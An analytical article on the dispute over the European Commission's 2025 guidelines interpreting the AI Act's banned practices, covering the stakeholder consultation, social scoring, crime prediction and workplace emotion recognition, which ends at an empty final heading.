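# The dispute over the European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices, 2024–2025

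## The bans, the consultation and the parties

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring and the reading of employees' emotions. The wording of the bans leaves much open to interpretation, and in late 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked outsiders how it should interpret them. Digital-rights groups wanted wide bans with few exceptions, while companies wanted clear limits that would spare their products. The Commission published its interpretation as a set of guidelines on 4 February 2025.

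The Act sorts AI systems into four classes. Article 5 bans practices whose risk the legislators judged unacceptable. High-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, remain legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. A third class, which includes deepfakes, is subject to transparency duties. The Act does not regulate the rest. The bans apply both to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it at work.

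Article 5 originally listed eight banned practices. The examples below come from *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that follows the Commission's guidelines.

| Article 5(1) | Banned practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | A chatbot that promotes self-harm |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likelihood of harm | A toy that urges children to try dangerous challenges |
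| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unfair or out-of-context treatment | A welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from skin colour |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Police software that predicts rioting from facial features |
| (e) | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping | A tool that gathers faces in bulk from social media |
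| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | A call centre that tracks its staff's anger |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data, such as face or voice, to infer race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits | A platform that guesses sexual orientation from photos to target adverts |
| (h) | Identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement, outside listed exceptions | Police cameras in a shopping mall that pick out wanted people |

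A system falls under a ban only if it meets all of the ban's conditions. The ban on manipulation has four: someone sells or uses an AI system; the system employs subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; those techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it; and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Most of the dispute is about how much it takes to satisfy conditions like these.

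### Guidelines without binding force

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the bans in practice. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that they are non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Courts can therefore still rule against a company that fully follows the guidelines, or in favour of a campaign group that opposes them.

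The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, two days before the guidelines came out. Versions in all the EU's official languages followed only on 29 July. From 2 August, companies could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, and other offenders up to €35 million. Member states had until the same day to name the authorities that would police the bans. For the six months before then, there was no regulator. The Commission held that the bans still had direct effect, so a person harmed by a banned practice could ask a national court for an injunction.

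### Four weeks and 88 questions

The consultation ran from 13 November to 11 December 2024. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, sent out a questionnaire in English only, with a character limit on the answers. The accompanying text indicated how the Commission was inclined to interpret some of the terms, but respondents had no draft of the guidelines to comment on. On the bans, the AI Office asked which elements needed clarifying, whether respondents knew of real systems that met all the conditions, and which borderline systems they were unsure about.

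The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, to analyse the replies. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports that the consultation had 88 questions, some of them administrative. It gives no overall total for replies, but the 72 from Germany made up 18.8%, which implies a total of about 383. On the manipulation ban, 204 respondents wanted the banned techniques explained, 193 wanted to know what counted as "significant harm", and only 28 saw nothing to clarify.

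Respondents chose their own category:

| Category | Share of replies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry organisations, providers and deployers | 47.2% | 181 |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% | 54 |
| Academia | 10.7% | 41 |
| Public authorities | 8.1% | 31 |
| Citizens | 5.7% | 22 |
| Others | 13.3% | 51 |

Business thus outnumbered civil society by more than three to one. CEPS calls the sample skewed and warns that it may not represent the people whom AI systems affect most. The warning is fair, but the skew is poor evidence of who influenced the guidelines. A consultation is not a vote, and a single reply may come from one start-up or from a federation with hundreds of members; about 18% of respondents answered on behalf of other organisations. The respondent categories are also rough, since a public agency that uses AI could have called itself a deployer. The 31 replies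 from public authorities understate the role of governments, which had their own channel. Any influence should appear as a match between what a party asked for and what the Commission wrote, though a match may only mean that the drafters already agreed.

### The parties

The most detailed public demands from the digital-rights side are in *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*, a joint statement by the AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, addressed to the AI Office and the Commission. It is signed by 23 organisations and four individuals. The organisations include Access Now, Amnesty International, the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), and groups that work on racism, disability and migration. Stieffatre's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*, a news item for Agence Europe, dates the statement to 16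 January 2025 but gives only 21 signatories, and the copy in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation* lacks two of the organisations. By that date the consultation had been closed for five weeks and the guidelines were less than three weeks away, so the statement added public pressure to the replies that members such as Access Now had already sent in.

In part of the statement, the signatories criticise the consultation process. They object to the short deadline, the character limits, and the lack of advance notice, a draft and accessible formats for feedback. They also call some of the questions leading, citing the second question on the definition of AI, which asked only for software that should fall outside the definition and so invited people only to narrow it. The wording that CEPS reproduces supports this criticism, but the question was not typical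 of the whole form. On manipulation, for instance, the AI Office asked respondents for concrete systems that they thought the ban covered, and about a quarter said they knew of some.

The business respondents that CEPS names include Microsoft, the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security, the Polish lender Alior Bank, the French Banking Federation and MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology makers. The full answers of one trade body, the Federation of European Data and Marketing (FEDMA), are public. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* asks the Commission to leave lawful marketing, personnel management and fraud prevention outside the bans. A few respondents fit neither camp, such as the consumer organisation BEUC and the French data-protection authority, CNIL.

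Governments had other ways to give their views besides the questionnaire. The European Commission consulted them through the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and also consulted the European Parliament. Before the Commission drafted the guidelines, governments had also negotiated over the text of the Act itself. They won exceptions for police in Article 5 and a clause in Article 2(3) that excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes from the Act.

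### Reading the bans broadly or narrowly

The separate disputes stem from a disagreement about how to interpret the bans. The AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition argue that the bans exist to prevent harm and that the Commission must therefore interpret them broadly, guided by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission promises a "proportionate" interpretation that protects fundamental rights and safety "while promoting innovation and providing legal certainty".

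The European Commission is blunter in its passage on penalties, where it states that the scope of the bans "should be interpreted narrowly" because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and attract the highest fines. Only the second reason supports a narrow reading. Heavy penalties are a conventional ground for strict interpretation, because people need to know in advance what they can be punished for. The first reason, if anything, favours reading the bans broadly, since it means the banned practices do grave damage to other people's freedom.

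The argument from prevention has its own weakness, because a broad reading can extend the meaning of a word but cannot remove a condition that the legislators put in. For example, the coalition wanted the ban on crime prediction to cover forecasts of behaviour with administrative as well as criminal consequences, and to include risk assessments in migration control. Article 5 refers to a "criminal offence", so the Commission placed predictions of administrative offences out of scope. The text is hard to read any other way, even for someone who regrets the result.

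The business federation FEDMA asked that every banned practice require intent or gross negligence, and that harm to a single person not be enough if the company acted in good faith. But the manipulation ban covers systems that distort behaviour "with the objective or with the effect" of doing so, so it does not require intent. FEDMA also wanted a threshold of harm so high that, by its own account, national criminal law probably already punishes the practices that would meet it, so the ban would change very little.

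The Commission interprets some parts of the bans narrowly, but it gives the word "use" a broad meaning. A deployer who misuses a system in a way nobody could have foreseen may still break a ban, and an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions is still responsible even if the supplier's contract forbids it.

### What counts as an AI system

The bans apply only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) of the Act defines by seven elements. The most contested is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and 142 respondents gave it the top score for needing clarification. Many of them wanted the definition to exclude ordinary software such as tax calculators, spreadsheet macros, decision trees and logistic regression (a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of an outcome). FEDMA proposed that AI should mean systems that learn from data or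 adjust their behaviour after deployment, as opposed to systems that follow fixed rules.

Others in the consultation warned that developers would then relabel their products to escape the law. The coalition opened its statement with the same worry, that a developer could rebuild an AI system as a set of rules, with the same function and risks, and avoid any obligations under the Act. It gave the example of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The coalition said SyRI looked simple and explainable but did devastating damage, above all to racialised people and people with a migrant background.

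SyRI is good evidence that harm does not depend on clever algorithms. It is a weaker argument about the AI Act, because a court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020 on human-rights grounds, years before the Act existed. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory text, also counts against the coalition's position, because it distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and excludes systems that run only on rules written by people.

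FEDMA's test does not fit the law either. Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, but it does not have to. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they added a list of technical codes for AI systems that lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" separately from machine learning. Systems such as logistic regression are harder to classify, because they learn their weights from past data but then stay fixed. The Commission addressed the definition in a separate set of guidelines, which the document on the bans merely refers to.

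### When a system escapes a ban

A system that Article 5 does not ban may still be regulated under other parts of the Act. The European Commission expects most systems that fall under an exception to a ban to count as high-risk. Other high-risk systems include emotion recognition outside the banned settings, credit scoring, and software that decides who may receive welfare benefits. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law apply in any case. These other rules made a narrow reading of the bans easier to accept in February 2025, when the main high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026.

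They did not arrive, because the European Parliament and Council of the EU, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers the three examples above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. The Commission, which had proposed the delay, said it would help businesses and avoid stifling innovation, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*. High-risk systems in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A welfare-scoring tool that falls just outside the social-scoring ban therefore has no high-risk duties for now, and an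 existing one may be free of those duties for more than three years.

The same regulation added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Smalley's *European Council includes ban on nudification tools in its proposal* traces the addition to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale from late December 2025. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

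The legislators wrote the limits of the new bans into the law. A provider breaks them only if the system is meant for such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and reasonable safeguards are missing. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The presidency of the Council of the EU (2026), where the member governments sit, reported in April that negotiators wanted the bans "framed narrowly" so as not to cover harmless systems. This differs from interpreting an older ban narrowly after the fact, because providers and victims can both see in the text what is banned.

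### Enforcement so far

No fine or order under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026, sixteen months after fines became possible. One reason is that some member states have not yet set up their enforcers. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban. Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament has not passed the law or set a date for the vote.

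The 2026 regulation moves part of the enforcement from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office now has sole charge of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and impose fines and daily penalty payments. National authorities still supervise employers, schools and welfare agencies that use other companies' systems. The guidelines are non-binding, but they carry weight at both levels. The European Parliament and Council of the EU kept a clause in Article 99 that requires member states to take the guidelines into account when they set and enforce penalties, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, which wrote them.

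## Social scoring: welfare, credit and fraud scores

Welfare agencies, banks and insurers score people as a matter of routine, and Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans only part of that scoring. An AI system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It evaluates or classifies people, singly or in groups, over a certain period of time.
- It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
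- The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
- The treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

A bank's software may give a low score to a loan applicant who missed payments on earlier loans, and the bank may refuse the loan as a result. The software has evaluated a person over time, based on behaviour, and to that person's detriment. The refusal is lawful only because the data come from the same financial context as the loan and refusal is a proportionate response to missed payments. Much ordinary scoring similarly meets every condition of the ban except the last, so most of the argument is about that condition's words "unrelated", "unjustified" and "disproportionate".

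CEPS counted 168 consultation respondents who wanted clarification on the evaluation element of the social scoring ban, 146 on unrelated contexts, 142 on detrimental treatment and 134 on unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The first figure may be high only because a single tick-box on the form covered evaluation, the period of time, social behaviour and personal characteristics. Seventy-four respondents said they knew of a real system that met every condition, and 85 said they knew of a system they could not classify.

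### Welfare, visas and jobseekers

The AI Act civil society coalition and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition wanted the Commission to state that the ban covers scoring already under way in Europe, "especially in welfare and migration procedures". Access Now had argued the same in its own reply to the questionnaire and cited more cases.

Access Now asked for a broad reading of "social behaviour" and pointed to Denmark, where it said that fraud-detection algorithms treated an "unusual" living arrangement as a main sign of fraud, which disadvantaged migrant families and disabled people. It also wanted "personal characteristics" to include data used as a proxy for something else. Its example was the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Access Now said that using postcodes in this way led to discrimination against poor people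 and people with a migrant background.

In Access Now's view, two other systems met every condition of the ban. The British Home Office sorted visa applicants into green, yellow and red streams, partly by nationality, and a red rating sharply lowered the chance of a visa. It suspended the tool in 2020. Austria's public employment agency, AMS, divided jobseekers into people who needed no help, people who might benefit from retraining, and people it considered unemployable, who would get less support. The data included gender, age, disability and citizenship, and Access Now said that women, disabled people and people over 30 fared worse.

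Neither case fits the ban that neatly. The British tool can only be an illustration, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. It also may not have evaluated anyone "over a certain period of time" if it rated each application just once. More importantly, a visa office needs to know an applicant's nationality, and a job centre has reasons to ask a jobseeker's age, so it is hard to argue that the data came from an unrelated context. The remaining complaint is that the treatment was unjustified, and it is a strong one because nationality and gender are not things a person has done.

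Access Now wanted the phrase "unrelated contexts" in Article 5(1)(c) to rule out excessive data collection, the merging of public and private databases, and data sharing among authorities. The Act cannot be read that broadly, because Article 5(1)(c) applies only where a score leads to bad treatment. A merged database that produces no score therefore cannot violate it. Data-protection law deals with those practices directly.

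It had better grounds for asking that authorities be required to prove that their systems fall outside the ban. It cited Swedish welfare authorities that had refused to release information to journalists. Claimants who cannot find out what data went into their score have little chance of proving that the data were irrelevant.

### Banks, actuaries and marketers

Business groups argued that credit scoring, insurance pricing, fraud detection and customer segmentation are lawful, and wanted the Commission to say so. In some requests, they asked only for clarification. For example, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2024) asked what counts as a "characteristic" of a person. In others, they asked for exemptions, which would keep a whole activity outside a ban however a company carried it out.

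The marketing federation FEDMA wanted an exemption for lawful marketing and personnel management. This exemption is circular, because customer segmentation that meets all the conditions of Article 5(1)(c) is not lawful. But FEDMA could cite recital 31, under which the ban should not affect lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose.

AFME's main request was for an exemption, though it presented this as a clarification. It argued that financial-crime monitoring, credit scoring, marketing and risk management should be out of scope because they are mandatory and other rules already govern them. Banks must look for money laundering and check whether consumers can repay, but no law requires them to do marketing, and a duty to assess borrowers does not determine which data a bank may use.

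The Actuarial Association of Europe defended insurance prices that depend on age or disability. It argued that such prices match premiums to risk, and that a ban could disrupt the pooling of risk and leave fewer personal policies on the market. This economic argument is serious, but the association's claim that the pricing is fair holds only if fairness means that all customers pay for their own risk, including risks they did not choose.

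AFME and the Actuarial Association of Europe made these arguments under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, but left the boxes on social scoring blank. The social-scoring ban arguably posed a greater risk to the actuaries, because under it treatment is judged against a person's behaviour, and age and disability are not behaviour. Other respondents did raise the issue under social scoring, and CEPS reports many calls for definitions that would not accidentally cover credit scoring or fraud prevention.

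### Broad terms, conditional exceptions

The European Commission interpreted the opening terms of the ban about as broadly as the rights groups had wanted. Under its guidelines, a score may be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include address, income, household members, level of debt and type of car. This largely settles the question of postcodes, since an address counts as a personal characteristic whether or not it is a proxy for anything else.

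On credit scores, the European Commission relied on a December 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating these scores was profiling under data-protection law. The Commission concluded that such a score may also be an evaluation under Article 5(1)(c), and that the ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, so buying scores from another company does not exempt a lender. The ban covers credit scoring only if its other conditions are also met.

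The ban also requires scoring over a period of time, so a one-off rating from a single context is not enough, although the European Commission warned against using this to get round the ban. Its example is a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors feed a system that rates whether migrants are likely to abscond. If the data span a period of time, the ban "may apply". Yet the list of lawful scoring includes using camp data, such as how well people complied with the rules, to decide on resettlement or employment. The Commission justifies this by saying the data are relevant, but does not explain why, and adds that the authority must follow EU migration law. The coalition had wanted migration scoring named as banned.

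The AI output must also play a "sufficiently important role". In the earlier questionnaire, this phrase concerned how much the AI contributes to the score. The European Commission repeats that version, but then gives an example in which the score must play a sufficiently important role in the final decision. An agency could use this second version as a defence by showing that its staff weighed other facts and decided for themselves. The defence is weaker if the score determines who gets inspected, because the Commission counts extra fraud inspections as unfavourable treatment, even if they cause no particular harm. The score has then already led to that treatment, whatever the inspectors conclude.

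The rights groups got most of what they asked for on the burden of proof. A system's provider and deployer must show that the practice is legitimate and justified, and disclose how the system works and where its data come from, but only when a regulator checks the system. The duty would therefore not have helped the journalists in Sweden.

Several of the European Commission's examples of banned scoring also resemble the rights groups' cases. In one, which closely follows the Dutch scandal, a tax authority profiles child benefit recipients by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops payments and demands money back. In another, a labour agency scores unemployed people on marital status, chronic illness and addiction. This is close to the Austrian case, except that the Commission accepts age as a relevant factor, and age was among the traits Access Now had complained about.

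Businesses got their list of lawful practices, with conditions attached. The European Commission names credit scoring, insurance underwriting, fraud detection, staff evaluation and targeted advertising as practices that are not banned in themselves. Each stays outside the ban only if the data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate, so the same line of business can fall on either side:

| Activity | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
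|---|---|---|
| Credit | A lender scores customers on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in line with consumer law | A credit agency decides who gets a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics |
| Insurance | A car insurer moderately raises the premium of a driver whose tracking device records speeding | A life insurer refuses customers or raises premiums because of unrelated spending data from their bank |
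| Fraud detection | A company looks at a customer's transactions and past history | A welfare agency looks at a spouse's nationality or at behaviour on social media |

This is a better answer than the exemptions FEDMA and AFME wanted, because harm depends more on the data and the consequences than on the industry, but it gives companies less certainty. For consumer credit, a separate directive specifies what lenders may consider and forbids them to take information from social networks. Where no such law exists, a company has to judge for itself what a regulator will consider relevant.

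### A welfare-fraud score, condition by condition

Suppose a welfare agency pays a housing allowance that depends on who lives in the household. It trains a model on past fraud cases. Every month the model gives each recipient a score based on their postcode and two years of data about the household's composition. Inspectors visit the recipients with the highest scores at home and decide for themselves whether there has been fraud.

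| Condition | How the agency would read it | How the rights groups would read it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation over a period of time | A routine check of claims | Monthly scoring on two years of data | Met |
| Behaviour or characteristics | Ordinary administrative data | Facts about people's homes and families | Met |
| Score leads to unfavourable treatment | Inspectors make the decision | The score determines who gets a visit | Met |
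| Unrelated context | Recipients supplied the data for this allowance | A postcode has no connection with honesty | Household: not met; postcode: open |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | Stopping fraud is legitimate and a visit is mild | People come under suspicion without having done anything | Open |

The result depends on whether the data are relevant. Household composition probably passes, because the allowance depends on it and lying about it is a typical form of fraud. The answer could differ for other benefits. The European Commission, for example, considers family status neither relevant nor justified as an indicator of fraud in student housing grants. And if the model gave households high scores merely because they were unusual, as Access Now says happened in Denmark, the agency would have to show how being unusual is related to fraud.

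It is harder to judge whether a postcode is relevant. The agency would argue that it is statistically relevant because past fraud was more common in some areas. The rights groups would answer that inspectors find more fraud where they look more often, and that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or poverty. The European Commission does not say whether a correlation is enough. It objects to data with "no apparent connection or relevance for the assessment of fraud". That wording favours the rights groups, because an apparent connection sounds like one that an official could explain, such as the link between a false address and fraud.

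But the European Commission also writes that an agency could use lawfully collected data that are relevant for allocating the benefit. The postcode qualifies if the allowance varies with local rents, even though the rent level is no reason to suspect anyone of fraud. The rights groups would then have to argue under the other half of the condition that extra inspections are unjustified. A regulator who followed the Commission on the burden of proof would ask the agency for its reasons, and the agency should lose if it could show only a correlation. It would probably win if it dropped the postcode. If it stopped payments because of the score, it could lose even with better data, because stopping payments is far harsher than an inspection.

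### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans a narrower kind of scoring, which predicts crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime. CEPS counted 119 respondents who wanted "solely" clarified. The European Commission answered that other elements in the assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile.

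Access Now gave ProKid and ETIAS as examples of systems it thought the ban covered. ProKid, which the Dutch police introduced in 2011, predicts whether a child will end up on a police register in connection with a crime. Police monitored families as a result, and some of the families faced referral to child-protection services. ETIAS is the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, and its rules provide for profiling travellers for migration, security and health risks.

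The European Commission came close to accepting the case against ProKid. It describes a police tool that rates children partly by the risk levels of their siblings and friends, and considers it likely to fall under the ban. But that tool predicts "future violent and property offending", while ProKid predicts registration by the police, so it remains unclear whether predicting a proxy for crime is enough for the ban to apply. The case against ETIAS is weaker. A health risk is not an offence, and whether overstaying is one may depend on the country, although the Commission notes that classification under national law is not conclusive.

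Banks worried that the ban would catch their checks on customers. AFME pointed out that recital 42 mentions only "financial fraud" as out of scope. In *The European AI Office Multi-stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), FIA and FIA EPTA, two trade bodies for derivatives and trading firms, asked for all financial-crime checks to be excluded, including those for money laundering, sanctions and market abuse. They had good reason to ask, since the law obliges banks to report suspicious funds whether or not fraud is involved. The European Commission excluded the checks that companies run to protect their own interests, as long as predicting crime is incidental. It set stricter conditions for money-laundering checks, which banks are legally required to run. These stay outside the ban if the bank uses only the data specified in the relevant law and a person verifies the result.

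The European Commission also left predictions about places, such as which districts are likely to see burglaries, outside the ban in Article 5(1)(d). If the software then uses a district's score to rate a resident, it is profiling a person and the ban can apply. The ban also excludes administrative offences, which creates an awkward boundary for tax authorities. Software that uses dual nationality and number of children to look for likely tax criminals is normally illegal. If the authority uses the same software to look for tax "irregularities", the ban no longer applies, even if the checks turn up evidence of a crime. Taxpayers would then have to rely on the ban on social scoring.

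## Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Inferring emotions is enough to break the ban, whereas social scoring is banned only if the score leads to bad treatment. A call centre that uses software to track its agents' anger therefore breaks the ban even if it never disciplines anyone. Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk.

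Recital 44 justifies the ban by citing doubts about the science and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor. The science is in doubt because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does not always express them the same way.

The Commission cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that people scowl when angry, or smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But angry people often do not scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Software can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. In 2025 Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data-protection authority (AP), extended the criticism to other signals. He said that a high heart rate is not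 always a sign of fear and that a loud voice does not always express anger, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*. This is a regulator's judgement and not new data. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, had made a stronger claim in its comments to the AP, citing a "complete lack of scientific evidence" that the systems work. Barrett's review does not support a claim that strong, though a link slightly better than chance is no basis for judging an individual employee.

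The two reasons support different bans. If the science is bad, it is just as bad in a shop or at a border, which supports a ban everywhere. Amnesty International (2025) and other groups asked the AP for something close to that, a ban wherever human rights are at stake. Unequal power explains why the ban singles out work and education, but Access Now found it "incomprehensible" that the legislators had left out police and border authorities, where the imbalance is greatest. That criticism of the Act is fair, but only the legislators could extend the ban.

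In the consultation, 155 respondents wanted the Commission to clarify what it means to infer emotions, 154 asked about workplaces and education, and 143 asked about the exceptions. CEPS also counted 94 respondents who had or knew of a system they could not classify, 74 who knew of one they thought was banned, and 64 who knew of one they thought the exception allowed.

### Fatigue, smiles and intentions

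Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that warns a drowsy driver does not infer an emotion. It also excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions and gestures, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which defends civic freedoms, accepted excluding pain and fatigue from the ban but not smiles, because smiles are open to interpretation. It also wanted the ban to cover labels such as "suspicious" or "untrustworthy", which companies could use in place of emotions.

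Business groups wanted a narrower definition. AIOTI, an industry alliance for AI and connected devices, argued that response times and the ratio of silence to talking are not emotions. The App Association, which represents small developers, asked for less subjective terms, many examples and a focus on intended uses. Little of its answer was specific to emotions, since it gave almost the same one under several other bans.

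The Commission interpreted "emotion" broadly to include intentions, and said that a company cannot escape the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". It followed the recital on smiles, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer may not infer from a missing smile that a worker is unhappy.

ECNL's concern about smiles has some merit. The ban stops a supermarket from tracking its cashiers' happiness but apparently not from just counting their smiles, although both practices put the same pressure on cashiers to look cheerful. Recital 18 made it hard for the Commission to reach a different conclusion.

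By the same logic, AIOTI is right that a pause is not an emotion, but the software it described uses pauses and response times for "sentiment analysis". If that software labels an agent frustrated because of a long silence, it has inferred an emotion.

The inclusion of intentions affects exam monitoring. ECNL cited Rosalyn, a system that monitors candidates' eye movements, voice and keystrokes for signs of cheating, and argued that no safeguard could make it legal in the EU. The Commission allows software that tracks where candidates look, provided it does not also detect emotions such as anxiety. Reporting that a student kept looking away from the screen should therefore be legal, because it describes behaviour. ECNL's argument is much stronger against a system that concludes the student means to cheat, since that is closer to inferring an intention.

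### Aggression and the safety exception

Access Now mainly feared that schools and employers would use the safety exception to deploy "aggression detection", which it called the most dangerous form of emotion recognition and racially biased. There is some evidence of bias, at least in programs that analyze faces. Amnesty's letter cites a 2019 article by Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of basketball players through two commercial programs and found that the programs attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white ones.

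Access Now asked the Commission to state that the safety exception covers only fatigue detection, so that it would not cover aggression detection. In the same reply, it correctly noted that fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. Fatigue detection therefore needs no exception, and if the Commission had accepted both points, the safety exception would have covered nothing. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

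Even if legislators added the exception just to remove doubt, as Access Now could argue, it would still cover more than fatigue. A system that looks for drowsy drivers might also detect distress, for example, and its maker would want to know that it was legal to sell. An exception that reassured the maker would cover a system that infers an emotion for safety reasons. Access Now's stronger argument was that emotion recognition is too unreliable to count as a safety tool and could put lives at risk.

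The Commission kept the exception but interpreted it narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. The use must be strictly necessary and limited in time, scale and the people it covers, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. For instance, an employer may measure stress or poor concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to assess their performance.

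ECNL wanted the Commission to drop the word "therapeutic" from its guidance on medical uses, because companies could use it to justify untested products. The Commission kept the word but limited it to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. It also accepts systems that help autistic employees or students. It suggests these systems could interpret colleagues' emotions, which would mean reading the faces of people who don't benefit from them.

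One of the Commission's examples is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. The Commission classes this as emotion recognition but does not say whether the safety exception permits it. Suppose a school installs such a system in its corridors:

- Preventing an assault protects life and health, so the school's purpose qualifies.
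- To find the few students who might attack someone, the system has to monitor all of them, all day. This is hard to reconcile with the limits on time, people and scale.
- The system will mistake some loud or excited students for furious ones, and staff may then treat them as dangerous.
- The school has less intrusive options, such as more staff in the corridors or software that detects an actual fight from blows and falls. The latter does not infer emotions at all.

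The school could reply that by the time software detects a blow, somebody is already hurt. Predicting violence could prevent the injury, but only if the prediction is accurate, and recital 44 records doubts about that. The school would probably lose, but a secure unit for students with a record of violence would have a better case if it used the system for a short period and had a written expert opinion that it was needed. Access Now wanted the Commission to rule out even that use, but the Commission did not.

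### Typing patterns and text

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission limited the ban to inferences from biometric data, based on Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from such data. The ban does not use that term, but the Commission applied the definition "for consistency reasons", because the Act's high-risk and transparency rules for emotion recognition depend on it.

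The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, so an employer may not use AI to infer from the rhythm of an employee's typing that she is angry, but it may still analyse the words she types for the same purpose without breaching the ban. The Act defines biometric data broadly, which makes this limit less severe. The definition includes voice, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity, and, unlike the one in data-protection law, it does not require that the data could identify anyone. Software that analyses a call-centre agent's tone of voice therefore uses biometric data, but a product that transcribes the call and analyses only the words might escape the ban.

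There is a good argument against the Commission's view that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The legislators defined "emotion recognition system" but did not use the term in the ban, so they may well have meant something else, and an employer has the same power over staff whether it analyses their faces or their emails. In the Commission's favour, recital 44 links the risk of discrimination and intrusion to inferences from biometric data. The Commission also applied the whole definition, which extends the ban to inferring intentions, although the ban itself mentions only emotions. A court would probably accept this interpretation, but it is hard to defend as policy because text analysis is an easy way to monitor office workers.

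The rights groups hardly contested the limit to biometric data. It was already in the consultation questionnaire, and neither Access Now nor ECNL objected to it in their answers on this ban. According to DataGuidance, the AP had also described emotion recognition in terms of biometric data before the consultation opened.

The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by December 2026, gives some workers wider protection than the AI Act. It forbids platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps from using automated systems to process any data about workers' "emotional or psychological state", not just biometric data. The AI Act also allows member states to adopt stricter rules to protect workers, and allows employers and unions to agree on such rules.

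### Staff, applicants and customers

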